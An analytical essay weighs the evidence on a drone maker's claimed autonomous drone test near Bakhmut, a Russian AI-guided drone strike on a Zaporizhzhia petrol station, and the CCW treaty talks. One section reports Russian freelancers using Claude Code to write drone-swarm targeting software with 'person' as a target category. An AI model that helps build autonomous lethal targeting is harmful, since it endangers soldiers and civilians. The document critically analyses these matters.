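In the 2024 test that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described in June 2026, no one chose a target more specific than an area, whereas at Borysivka a pilot chose the building before software took over. Of the reported attacks with new weapons, this test comes closest to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". The evidence for it is almost entirely Kokhanovskyy's account, and he was not present at the test.

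### What Kokhanovskyy described

Kokhanovskyy is the head and part-owner of the company Aero Center. He told New Scientist about the test at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). New Scientist published his account on 10 June.

According to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*, one of the fullest retellings, a Ukrainian military unit ran the test near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. Ten small four-rotor drones flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front. The flight took about ten minutes, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. The drones then went into what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. They sent back no video,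 and nobody could contact them. Kokhanovskyy said it was only a test and added, "We never implemented it more widely."

Accounts differ on whose test it was. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, writes that the drones belonged to Kokhanovskyy's company, Aero Center, and that the company checked the results. If so, it should have its own records. If a military unit ran everything, Kokhanovskyy was repeating what others had told him, which fits better with his statement that he was not present.

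In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, the flight instructor Roman Svitan described "Terminator" differently, as software that switches on when a drone loses contact with its operator. That would make it a backup for piloted drones, whereas the drones in Kokhanovskyy's account had no operator from the start. Svitan did not say he had seen the test, so he may have been explaining how units would normally use the software. In both accounts the software chooses the target, except when a pilot in Svitan's version has already marked one.

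### How anyone could know that soldiers died

Kokhanovskyy said that piloted drones flew over the area afterwards and that the targets hit were "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

This method is reasonable, but an overhead camera that shows two bodies and a wrecked truck usually can't show what killed the men or when. Shells, mines or piloted drones could have done the same damage on this heavily contested part of the front. Footage of the same ground shortly before the test, with no bodies in it, would make the case much stronger, but the press accounts of the interview don't mention any.

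The results were also less impressive than the name "Terminator" suggests. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything" the drones found would die, but each drone destroys itself on impact, so ten drones can make only ten attacks. If a separate drone hit each soldier and the truck, three of the ten succeeded. If the soldiers were in the truck, one drone could have hit all three. The other drones may have found nothing, missed, crashed, or hit something that the piloted drones did not spot. A success rate of 10–30% would be no better than the 30–50% that Kirichenko reported for drones flown by hand without AI, though ten drones are too few to compare the rates reliably.

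One academic who spoke to New Scientist thought the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is more effective militarily, according to Tom's Hardware. The low count fits that view. But according to an Ars Technica report summarised on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, it was unclear how well the drones had performed compared with pilots. Kokhanovskyy blamed existing restrictions for the project's lack of progress, according to dev.ua. A ban and a poor result could both have contributed to that lack of progress.

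The modest result makes the story slightly more believable. Someone inventing a success for autonomous drones would probably have claimed more than a couple of soldiers and a truck, and would not have volunteered that he had missed the test.

### Whether the date fits the fighting

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to mid-2024, two years before June 2026. But Glavnoe.in.ua reports Kokhanovskyy as saying that it happened during counteroffensive operations, and by mid-2024 Ukraine was on the defensive in the Bakhmut area, where the Russian attack on Chasiv Yar had begun that April. Ukraine's large counteroffensive, part of which was in the same area, had lasted from June to December 2023.

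The location is consistent with either year, since Russia captured Bakhmut in May 2023 and Chasiv Yar lies just to the west. The technology may be too, since dev.ua mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones were already finding and attacking vehicles without human help.

So either the test took place in 2023, nearly three years before the interview, or "counteroffensive" meant a local counterattack in 2024. A man recalling an event he did not attend could easily be off by a year, and the mismatch is too small to suggest he made the story up. But it makes the story harder to check, because anyone trying to match it with a unit's records or Russian casualties would have to search more than a year of fighting.

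### What others have confirmed

The story of a successful test that regulation then held back is useful to someone in Kokhanovskyy's position. Small Wars Journal reported in June that he wants Ukraine to relax its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. He is also building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step. But the story was awkward to tell at an embassy event, because it suggested that a Ukrainian unit had done what the government says its forces do not do.

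Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Niles reports that military officials did not respond to New Scientist's questions about it, and that Ukrainian officials at a news conference said humans have the final call. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems. Neither statement is a denial, because the commander was talking only about his pilots and the officials were describing a general policy, not what one unit did on one day. According to Small Wars Journal, Kyiv is unlikely ever to confirm the test, because officially Ukraine does not field weapons of this kind. Kyiv would therefore probably stay silent whether or not the test happened.

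As of early December 2026, no second witness seems to have come forward publicly, and nobody has named the unit. Svitan and the other Ukrainian specialists who spoke to Komersant Ukrainian accepted the story but added no evidence. According to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), The New York Times reported in August that a later Russian strike appeared to be the war's first documented case of a fully autonomous weapon choosing its own target. The newspaper evidently did not count Kokhanovskyy's account as documentation.

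The German broadcaster ntv, in *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), attributed the story to an arms producer who "claims" it. Other publications were less careful. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, called it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat, although the interview had appeared only one day earlier and nobody had confirmed the claim since. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz was writing of "at least two" dead, although Kokhanovskyy had said "a couple".

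The technical grounds for doubt are also weak. In June 2025, about a year after the supposed test, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) still described AI drones as something the two armies were racing to develop. But a trial of ten drones that nobody repeated could have taken place without amounting to a revolution. The test also avoided the hardest problem, telling soldiers from civilians and friends from enemies, because software that attacks every person and vehicle it finds does not have to distinguish between them.

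The story is probably true in outline, but the evidence is too thin to establish it. It takes little proof to accept that there were armed drones and dead soldiers near Chasiv Yar. But Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the details that make the case important, such as the absence of a pilot and what the software was instructed to do.

### Why this case fits the red line

In Kokhanovskyy's account, software chose what to attack, the intended targets included people, and no human selected them individually. In most of the other disputed cases, a person approved or marked the target, or outsiders could not tell whether anyone had.

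Kokhanovskyy can't have meant "everything" quite literally, because a drone that attacked everything in view would attack bushes too. The software must have had some target profile. He has not described it, but it presumably covered people and vehicles. If it covered only vehicles, and the soldiers died because they were in or near the truck, the drones would have killed people without targeting them. He said that the targets hit included soldiers, which suggests that the profile covered people but does not prove it.

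Mariarosaria Taddeo, professor of digital ethics and defence technologies at Oxford, objected to this lack of distinction. She said in France 24's *'Civilians will be put in harm's way' expert warns* (2026) that such systems are "fully indiscriminate" because they cannot tell a combatant from a child or an old person, or are not designed to. Another academic, whom Tom's Hardware did not name, objected that the attack robbed people of their dignity. Unlike Taddeo's objection, this one would still apply if the software could reliably recognise civilians.

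| | On Kokhanovskyy's account | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Did the machine pick the specific target? | Yes, nobody marked one before or during the flight | Whether choosing the area was already choosing the targets |
| Was the target a person? | Yes, soldiers as well as vehicles | The soldiers may have died in an attack on the truck |
| Could a human still stop it? | No, because the drones had no link | None, if his description is right |
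| How good is the evidence? | Poor: one named man, who was not present and makes drones | Nobody has published footage, records or a second account |

### Whether choosing the area was choosing the targets

A defender of the test could accept Kokhanovskyy's whole account and still say that people did the targeting, because the unit chose the section of the front. If it had good reason to believe that only Russian soldiers were there, everyone in the area was a lawful target, and the unit had decided that any of them could be killed, leaving the software only to locate them.

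Armies already use weapons in a similar way. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, says the British-supplied Brimstone missile can find and destroy tanks or other vehicles within a "target grid" that its operators assign. But this precedent does little to support the argument that humans still choose the targets. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Bronk describes Brimstone as the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon used in the war in Ukraine by then, so he evidently did not think that assigning a grid made the missile's choice a human one. Brimstone was also searching for vehicles, not people.

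The strength of the objection depends on the size of the area and what the unit knew about it. If a scout had watched two soldiers enter a trench, and a minute later the unit had told the drones to search only that trench, choosing the area would have been almost the same as choosing the men. But if 20 soldiers had been spread over a square kilometre, the unit would have given the same order whichever two of them died. The order would explain why some Russian soldiers died, but the software's search would have determined which ones.

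The ten-minute flight makes the difference larger. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres in that time, and a truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than six kilometres. People in the area at launch could have left before the drones arrived, and other people, or the truck itself, could have entered after launch.

The belief that only enemy soldiers are present must also be correct and remain so. According to InternetUA's summary, Ars Technica warned that sending drones to attack anything in an area requires careful planning and risks killing civilians or friendly troops. Svitan said there was no danger to friendly forces because the mode switches on well beyond their positions. His argument doesn't address the risk to civilians, and it holds only if the drone's reading of its own position is accurate. Even if only enemy soldiers were present, nobody was watching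 for those who were badly wounded or trying to surrender.

Soldiers who lay a minefield choose the area but not the people who later step on a mine, and the Red Cross counts mines as autonomous weapons. The people who launched the drones near Bakhmut also chose an area, and they knew just as little about whom they would kill.

The objection is much stronger as an argument about responsibility. Castellanos-Jankiewicz rejects the view that existing law is enough to hold the drones' commanders liable. He argues that international criminal law requires intent connected to a specific attack, so courts are unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. But the deaths in this test were foreseeable, because the unit reportedly sent the drones to kill whatever they found. If they had killed a villager, the commander could hardly have called the death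 unforeseeable, though a prosecutor would still have had to show what he knew about who was in the area.

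## The Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators had wreckage, including a computer whose code they could read, whereas the only evidence for Kokhanovskyy's test near Bakhmut is one man's account. The strike is therefore much better evidence that an army has used an autonomous weapon. It is weaker evidence that a machine has targeted people, because the software seems to have been searching for propane tanks.

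The New York Times broke the story on 24 August. One of the fullest summaries is *NYT* (2026) by Meduza, a news site run by Russian journalists in exile.

### The morning of 6 July

About half a dozen drones flew towards the station. They were Molniyas, cheap plywood aircraft that carry explosives up to 40 kilometres. A pilot normally flies a Molniya by radio, but these had no antennas and were not transmitting.

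One drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The first reports don't quite match this. According to Glavnoe.in.ua, the regional governor said that day that a drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there. The site reported two dead and nine injured at that point. The wall may have stood at the edge of the grounds, or another drone in the group may have got through and perhaps caused some of the injuries.

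Russian forces attacked petrol stations repeatedly that week. They hit stations in the Zaporizhzhia and Kharkiv regions on the same morning, according to DSnews.ua's *Окупанти зрання атакували АЗС у Запоріжжі та Харкові* (2026). Three days later a drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed one person, according to UNN's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). It isn't clear what guided the drones in these other attacks, but the pattern suggests that people had decided to attack petrol stations, whatever role software played after that.

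### What investigators found in the wreckage

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the remains of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. They found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is designed for robots and camera systems. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The company denied selling the modules in Russia but said that resellers offered them widely and that it could not track each one.

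The missing antennas and the Nvidia computers first led Ukrainian air-defence commanders to suspect that the drones were autonomous, according to ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* (2026). These features alone were weak evidence that software chose the target. A drone can navigate to a fixed point by comparing the ground below with stored images, as some cruise missiles have done for decades, and hit it without recognising anything there. The missing antennas suggest that nobody could steer the drones or call them off by radio, but they do not show how their targets were chosen.

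The code is stronger evidence. The computers had no encryption, so the experts could examine the terrain images stored for navigation and the code, which showed what kinds of objects the software was trained to recognise and attack. A drone that only had to reach a fixed point would not need to recognise objects.

It is unclear whether the readable code came from the drone that killed the three people or from a similar one. Meduza noticed that the New York Times article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Tom's Hardware refers to modules "recovered from this attack and from intact test drones", which does not settle the question. Drones flying in one group most likely carried the same software, so the uncertainty probably matters little.

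A larger weakness is that everyone known to have read the code was working on the Ukrainian side. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless and in stopping Western chips from reaching Russia. But it was making its claim about these drones before the New York Times report. Ukrainian specialists had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and within days of the strike Ukraine announced that it had shot down an AI-guided Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said the downed drone carried a circuit to blow it up if anyone opened its top cover. So the Russians tried to stop people from examining the computer, even though they left the code unencrypted.

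Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Some retellings dropped her qualifications. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) describes it as apparently the first time equipment operated by AI had killed anyone, which overlooks the reported deaths near Bakhmut. Bondar's narrower claim is also not certain. Her earlier CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluded that Russia had probably already fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and kept deploying it "despite resulting civilian casualties". Those casualties could have been injuries rather than deaths, so the report doesn't contradict her claim, but the Zaporizhzhia strike may be only the first well-documented case, not the first to occur.

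Russia does not seem to have responded publicly, either to deny that software guided the drone or to explain why its forces attacked the station. Neither Meduza nor The Insider carries a Russian comment on the strike. The Russian military channel Zvezda's September claim about autonomous target search would confirm only that the technology exists, not what happened on 6 July.

### Who chose the station and who chose the tank

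Accounts of the strike differ on how much of the target selection was automated. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that human operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The cybersecurity strategist Matthew Rosenquist says in a Help Net Security opinion piece, *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), that operators only sent the drone towards the area and the AI selected the target.

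The evidence best supports a mixed account, in which people chose the station and the kind of object to hit, and the software was supposed to choose the particular tank. According to ZN.UA, people programmed the drone to fly to a specific petrol station, not just to an area. People also decided what the software would look for, because someone has to train a recognition program on pictures of the things it is meant to find. The software then had to pick out an individual object at the station and dive on it.

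The drone's target is less certain than later retellings suggest. ZN.UA writes that propane tanks were "probably" the target, Tom's Hardware mentions "objects such as propane tanks", and Meduza offers them as an example. None of the three lists every category in the code. If cars were included, the drone may have been heading for a car at the pumps.

If people were on the list, this would be a very different case, but that alone would not settle it. Many ready-made recognition programs include people as a standard category, and a developer may leave it in without using it. One would also need to know which categories the drone was programmed to attack.

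There is also no published record of what the drone's camera captured or what, if anything, the software locked on to. The drone hit a wall before it reached any tank, so it may have crashed while still navigating, before it had selected a target. Reports that it "chose" its target are probably inferences from how the software worked.

Even if the drone did select a propane tank, whether that made it autonomous is debatable. A lawyer applying the American rules could reasonably call it semi-autonomous, because the propane tanks at one station are much closer to the Pentagon's "specific target group" than everything in a field near Bakhmut was.

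Whether the drone was autonomous depends on what it would have done if its navigation had been slightly off. People keep propane cylinders at food stalls, in gardens and on balconies. If the drone would have dived on any cylinder it saw after drifting over the wrong street, the operator's choice of station did not really limit it. Nobody had a link to correct it, either. The Red Cross definition also has no exception for target groups. "Autonomous" is therefore the better description, but the case is closer than most headlines suggested.

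### The Russian developers who used Claude

Less than three weeks after the New York Times report, another story about Russian AI drones appeared. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, announced in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that it had banned a group in Russia that was using Claude to build software for a swarm of explosive drones. The two stories are easy to confuse. When Castellanos-Jankiewicz mentions the three dead civilians, he links to a Guardian briefing whose headline is about Anthropic's statement.

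The group called its project "DronDoc" or "Serafim" and used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and test the code. The software would let the drones share information and coordinate. A small onboard language model would determine whether a drone attacked, observed or returned to base, and terminal guidance would steer it into its target and send the detonation command. The developers trained a recognition program on Ukrainian combat footage to classify objects as "enemy" or "friendly". According to Anthropic, the onboard model could select targets without a human in the loop, and its target categories included "person".

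Nothing in Anthropic's account connects this software to the strike in Zaporizhzhia, and the account mentions neither the strike nor the Molniya. The group was working on first-person-view drones and used a point in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target. The group started work in mid-May 2026, and according to Ukraine, Russia was already testing AI drones in Zaporizhzhia that month. Anthropic judged the developers to be freelancers, not a state body. They claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and others, but Anthropic could not verify this. They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reported no use in combat.

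The freelancers' software, though, is more clearly relevant to the red line. A drone that ran it as designed and attacked someone it had classified as a "person" would be targeting a human even in the narrowest sense. According to Anthropic, a small team developed the software with a commercial AI tool and a rented server.

### Killing people while aiming at an object

One way to tell what a weapon is targeting is to ask whether it would still attack if the scene were different. A drone looking for propane tanks would have attacked the petrol station even if nobody had been there. It would presumably not have attacked a crowded station that had no propane tanks or anything else on its target list. The presence of people therefore made no difference to the software, whereas a landmine does nothing until somebody steps on it.

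The drone killed the three people because it flew into a wall, which also counts against calling this the targeting of humans. A pilot could have made the same mistake, and so could the guidance system of a cruise missile aimed at the station. Few people would then say that the missile's computer had targeted Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii.

The best argument on the other side is that a propane tank is worth attacking partly because it explodes and destroys whatever is around it. At a petrol station on a Monday morning, that means cars, drivers and staff. If the Russian unit chose the tanks for this reason, calling them the target would be as misleading as saying that someone who shoots at a fuel drum beside a crowd is aiming only at the drum. The Red Cross's description of anti-personnel autonomous weapons includes those "used" to apply force to people, which leaves some room for this argument,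 although its proposed treaty clause is mostly about what triggers the weapon.

But nobody has documented the unit's motive. It may have wanted to burn fuel that the Ukrainian army could use, or to make ordinary life in Zaporizhzhia impossible. Repeated attacks on petrol stations would fit either aim.

Another problem with the argument is that, if the real aim was to kill the people at the station, it was the planners of the attack who targeted them. The software would only have been choosing which tank to hit in order to kill them. Stronger evidence that people were the real target would therefore make their targeting look less autonomous.

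The strike was thus probably an autonomous attack on an object, and it does not cross the red line as Guterres and Spoljaric worded it. A Norwegian news agency report, Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*, treats it the same way. It says nobody has confirmed a weapon that selects and attacks people without human involvement, then immediately describes the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

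A ban on targeting people would not have covered this drone if its software was set to detect only propane tanks, even though striking one endangers people who live nearby. The Red Cross's proposal to limit other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature" would have covered it, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature.

| | Zaporizhzhia strike | "DronDoc" software |
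|---|---|---|
| Did the machine pick the specific target? | Probably, among objects at a station that people had chosen | Designed to |
| Was the target a person? | Probably not; most likely a propane tank | "Person" was one of the target categories |
| Could a human still stop it? | No, the drone had no link | Unclear, but the design did not need one |
| How good is the evidence? | Good on the computer and the missing link, fair on the target, and all from the Ukrainian side | Good on the design, from the company whose tool the developers used; no reported attack |

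### Who is responsible for the deaths

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks about the strike, "Who intended those deaths?" He writes, "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim." A recognition program learns in training what a propane tank looks like, but nobody shows it the particular tank it will attack. The law requires attackers to verify their targets, but nobody looks at the target of a drone like this before impact, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards what the drone detected. He concludes that law built on individual intent cannot deal with such attacks.

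Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, defended autonomous weapons against their legal critics in 2013. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites him for the opposing view that the people who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for what it does, including any judgements it makes about precautions to protect civilians.

For this strike, Schmitt's position seems stronger. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone wanted these three people dead. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object is a war crime even if the attack misses. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It loses that protection only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Somebody made a human decision about a specific attack by entering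 this station as the drone's destination.

Such a charge has a precedent. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, and the alleged crimes included directing attacks at civilian objects. The people who planned those strikes had not selected individual victims either.

The risk to civilians was also obvious. If the crew launched the drone from 20 kilometres away and it flew at 100 kilometres an hour, it would have arrived after 12 minutes, when most of the drivers at the pumps would have been replaced by others. The crew could not have known who would be there, but they could be almost certain that somebody would. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A defence lawyer could reply that a drone hitting a nearby wall is not the ordinary course of events,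 so the charge of attacking a civilian object would be easier to prove than one based on the deaths.

Software can even make intent easier to prove. When a pilot dives on a fuel tank, his reasons are in his head, but here someone wrote the target categories into code that investigators could read. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right that we may never know what the drone detected, but a prosecutor would probably learn more from the target categories its makers programmed. Investigators may not be able to read the next version, since the Russians could encrypt it.

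His argument works better for a hypothetical strike. Suppose operators carefully test the same drone and send it to a military fuel depot, but it drifts off course, selects a gas cylinder at a food stall as its target and kills the cook. The operators did not intend to attack the stall or know that the drone would. International criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, so even serious carelessness might not be enough for a conviction. If a pilot had flown the drone, a court could at least ask him what he saw before the dive. This gap in criminal liability will matter more often if armies give their drones vaguer instructions.

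It is also hard to say who should answer for an attack like this one. Engineers trained the software, somebody decided which objects it would attack, a planner picked the station, a crew launched the drone and a commander presumably approved tests over a city. Blaming only whoever launched the drone might mean blaming a junior soldier who had no idea what was in the code. Moffett suggests that the crime lay in treating all fuel canisters as targets, which would place responsibility on people higher up. According to Euromaidan Press, preliminary Ukrainian assessments point to Russia's 50th Varyag brigade as the main user of the AI Molniya, alongside a unit called Rubicon. A prosecutor would still need to identify the individuals responsible.

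Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants companies that build such systems to be liable. Nvidia would be a poor candidate because it made a general-purpose computer, which it says it did not sell in Russia. Whoever wrote the targeting software would be a better candidate, but is probably in Russia and out of reach.

Russia itself is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces, whatever any individual soldier intended, and could owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone. Making Russia pay would be difficult, but it would be no easier if a pilot had flown the drone.

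## What a crossed line would mean for the treaty talks

The reports about Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia had been public for months when CCW member states met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most wanted to, but after an all-night session that ended early on 21 November, they settled for two more years of work on an "instrument" that may not be binding.

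People who think an army has already crossed the red line and people who think the world is only close to it often want the same treaty, but their arguments for it differ. If the line is only close, a treaty could prevent armies from crossing it. If an army has already crossed it, a treaty is more urgent, but a sceptic could say that it comes too late.

### Prevention, urgency and the fear of being late

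Guterres and Spoljaric have argued for prevention from the start, describing new rules as "a preventive measure" in the 2023 joint call by the UN and ICRC. Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, made the same argument at the August 2026 press conference. According to UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, she urged states to act before harmful practices became "entrenched and difficult to reverse", and said Guterres did not want them to wait for an atrocity.

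Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the matter is urgent because he thinks autonomous weapons have already killed people. His claim would also answer one of Russia's objections. In September Russia told the other CCW members that it saw no convincing case for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". If a machine has already targeted soldiers, a rule against such targeting would no longer be merely preventive.

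The argument that a ban would come too late is harder to find. Nobody made it in the September debate, not even the governments that oppose a treaty. Supporters of a treaty come closest when they warn against delay. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that "once the genie is out of the bottle", it is very hard to put back. *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (Foulkes, 2026) reports that campaigners feared the window for action was closing on the first day of the November conference. They meant to hurry governments, but anyone who took these metaphors literally would give up on a ban as soon as somebody proved a first use.

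Autonomous weapons could have been used against people without yet being in widespread use. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says activists believe that drones able to strike independently have been used "in some select instances" but not on a large scale. If the activists are right, and some of those strikes were aimed at people, an army has crossed the line but there is still time for a ban. An army finds it easier to give up a weapon it has tried once than one it has bought in bulk and trained thousands of soldiers to use.

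Time may be short, however, because Ukraine already has tens of thousands of drones that follow a target without a pilot, and some of them might need only better software to search for targets. Unlike the landmine ban, which had to deal with mines in the ground and in warehouses, a ban on drones that hunt people would also have to deal with ordinary drones that an army could convert.

### Earlier bans

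Armies had used chemical weapons on a huge scale before states banned them effectively. In 1899 many governments promised not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, which arguably did not break the letter of that promise, and both sides then fired gas shells for the rest of the war. States agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons, but they could still own them. They did not agree to a treaty against possessing them until 1993, after Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. By 2023 the countries that had declared stockpiles under that treaty had destroyed them. Syria's government used sarin in 2013, but hardly any army now plans to fight with gas.

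Anti-personnel mines had been killing people for decades when most states banned them in 1997. Members of the treaty have since destroyed tens of millions of mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack. Ukraine announced its withdrawal that year too. The war in Ukraine would put the same pressure on a ban on autonomous weapons.

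Blinding lasers are different, because states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently in 1995, before any confirmed use. A Chinese arms maker was already offering one for sale by then, and British warships had carried lasers to dazzle pilots in the Falklands War of 1982, though Britain said it never used them in action. The ban has held for three decades, which supports the ICRC's view that early bans work best. But it was fairly easy to agree on, since few armies thought they needed the weapon. Armies will probably be more reluctant to give up drones that choose their own targets, because such drones would help when radio links keep failing.

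So countries can generally still ban a weapon after armies have used it. Two of these three bans followed use on a massive scale, and both saved lives. But many people died first, and 78 years passed between the chlorine attack at Ypres and the treaty against possessing chemical weapons. If Kokhanovskyy's account of Bakhmut is true, drones that hunt people are past their first use but well short of mass use, and the three bans offer little evidence about that stage.

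The 1899 promise is the least encouraging precedent. It was an early, preventive rule with a narrow definition, and it failed in the first big war that followed. A ban on targeting people could have a similar gap if armies can still send autonomous drones to attack fuel tanks with people standing nearby.

### What the expert group agreed in September

From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's members met as a group of governmental experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Their task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. After 30 days of formal meetings, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in a session that ran into the following morning.

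In den Bosch presented the report four days later, at a meeting to prepare the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, contains his summary and the reactions. The group had agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons, something the American delegate said had "long eluded us". It had also agreed that existing law applies to these weapons, that users need to understand their likely effects, and that people remain accountable for what the weapons do.

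The central requirement is "control and human judgment", which armies need to comply with the laws of war. The report lists some measures for exercising them, but Mexico wanted a clearer definition. Norway said the task of working out "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie" was still ahead. Italy's delegate said people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly".

Much depends on how "indirectly" is interpreted. The unit that reportedly launched ten drones near Bakhmut could say that it had exercised human judgement if choosing an area, a time and a type of target is enough, but not if somebody must be able to see what the drone is about to hit. A government could therefore sign the report and still defend such an attack.

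Several states complained about what the group had removed. Ireland said the chair's draft of 5 June had recognised that these weapons need to be predictable, reliable and traceable, and that lawyers should review them again after modifications. The group removed all of this, along with the references to ethics. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Brazil said the group had diluted the language on prohibitions, and that the final version did not even recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

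Austria said that "a few delegations", which it did not name, made many of the changes at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, names the two countries and describes them as chipping away at the text. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Gault also reports that Russian and American diplomats weakened the September text.

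The report's most important omission for the red line is a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC told the meeting that such a ban was one of the "outstanding issues". A treaty that contained only the agreed elements would regulate autonomous weapons without forbidding "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

The ICRC still wanted negotiations to begin. Before the final session, it had called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for them. After the cuts, it called the result "a missed opportunity" but said that the report and the group's earlier work together were still sufficient. It probably cared more about starting negotiations than about the text they started from, and it worried that governments would just give the group more time. Its representative declared the group's mandate finished, calling it an "ex-mandate".

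### What governments wanted

By September, a majority of the CCW's 128 members had called for negotiations, including 47 states in a statement that Brazil delivered and the African members in another. They argued that more than ten years of discussion was enough and that technology was moving faster than the law. Austria also feared that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Sri Lanka came closest to asking for the red line to become law. It wants a ban on weapons that "target human beings directly".

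**Russia** said that existing law fully covers these weapons and that they could reduce the harm done by war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that takes. A state might then decide that entering a petrol station as a drone's destination counts as control, and other states would have no agreed standard by which to object. Russia also insisted that the CCW was the best place to discuss these weapons and that taking the subject elsewhere would be "counterproductive".

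**The United States** wanted the experts to continue clarifying how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. It said the experts had run out of time on some hard technical and legal questions, and proposed a mandate of several years with more meetings and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice. By November it was proposing five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

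**Israel** gave fewer reasons. It praised the CCW as the right forum and stressed that the September report did not commit anyone to a particular kind of agreement. NPR lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the states reluctant to accept binding rules.

Ukraine's position is harder to establish. The country did not speak in the September debate on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, groups it with the European and NATO states, many of which wanted negotiations. But Ukraine depends on drones more than almost any other country, and its government has been promoting autonomy. It has obvious reasons to want limits on Russia's weapons but not on its own.

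Some other states took positions in between. China favoured new rules for emerging technologies, but only on terms that every member could accept. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising the technology. Singapore said a binding treaty would be the "gold standard", but would hardly be effective if the countries most able to build these weapons stayed out.

Singapore's objection is probably the best of these. Brazil and Ireland can promise never to build drones that hunt people, but this does little to protect a soldier near Bakhmut. Still, insisting that every military power agree lets the countries that are furthest ahead decide whether there will be any rules at all.

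### Whether anyone cited the battlefield

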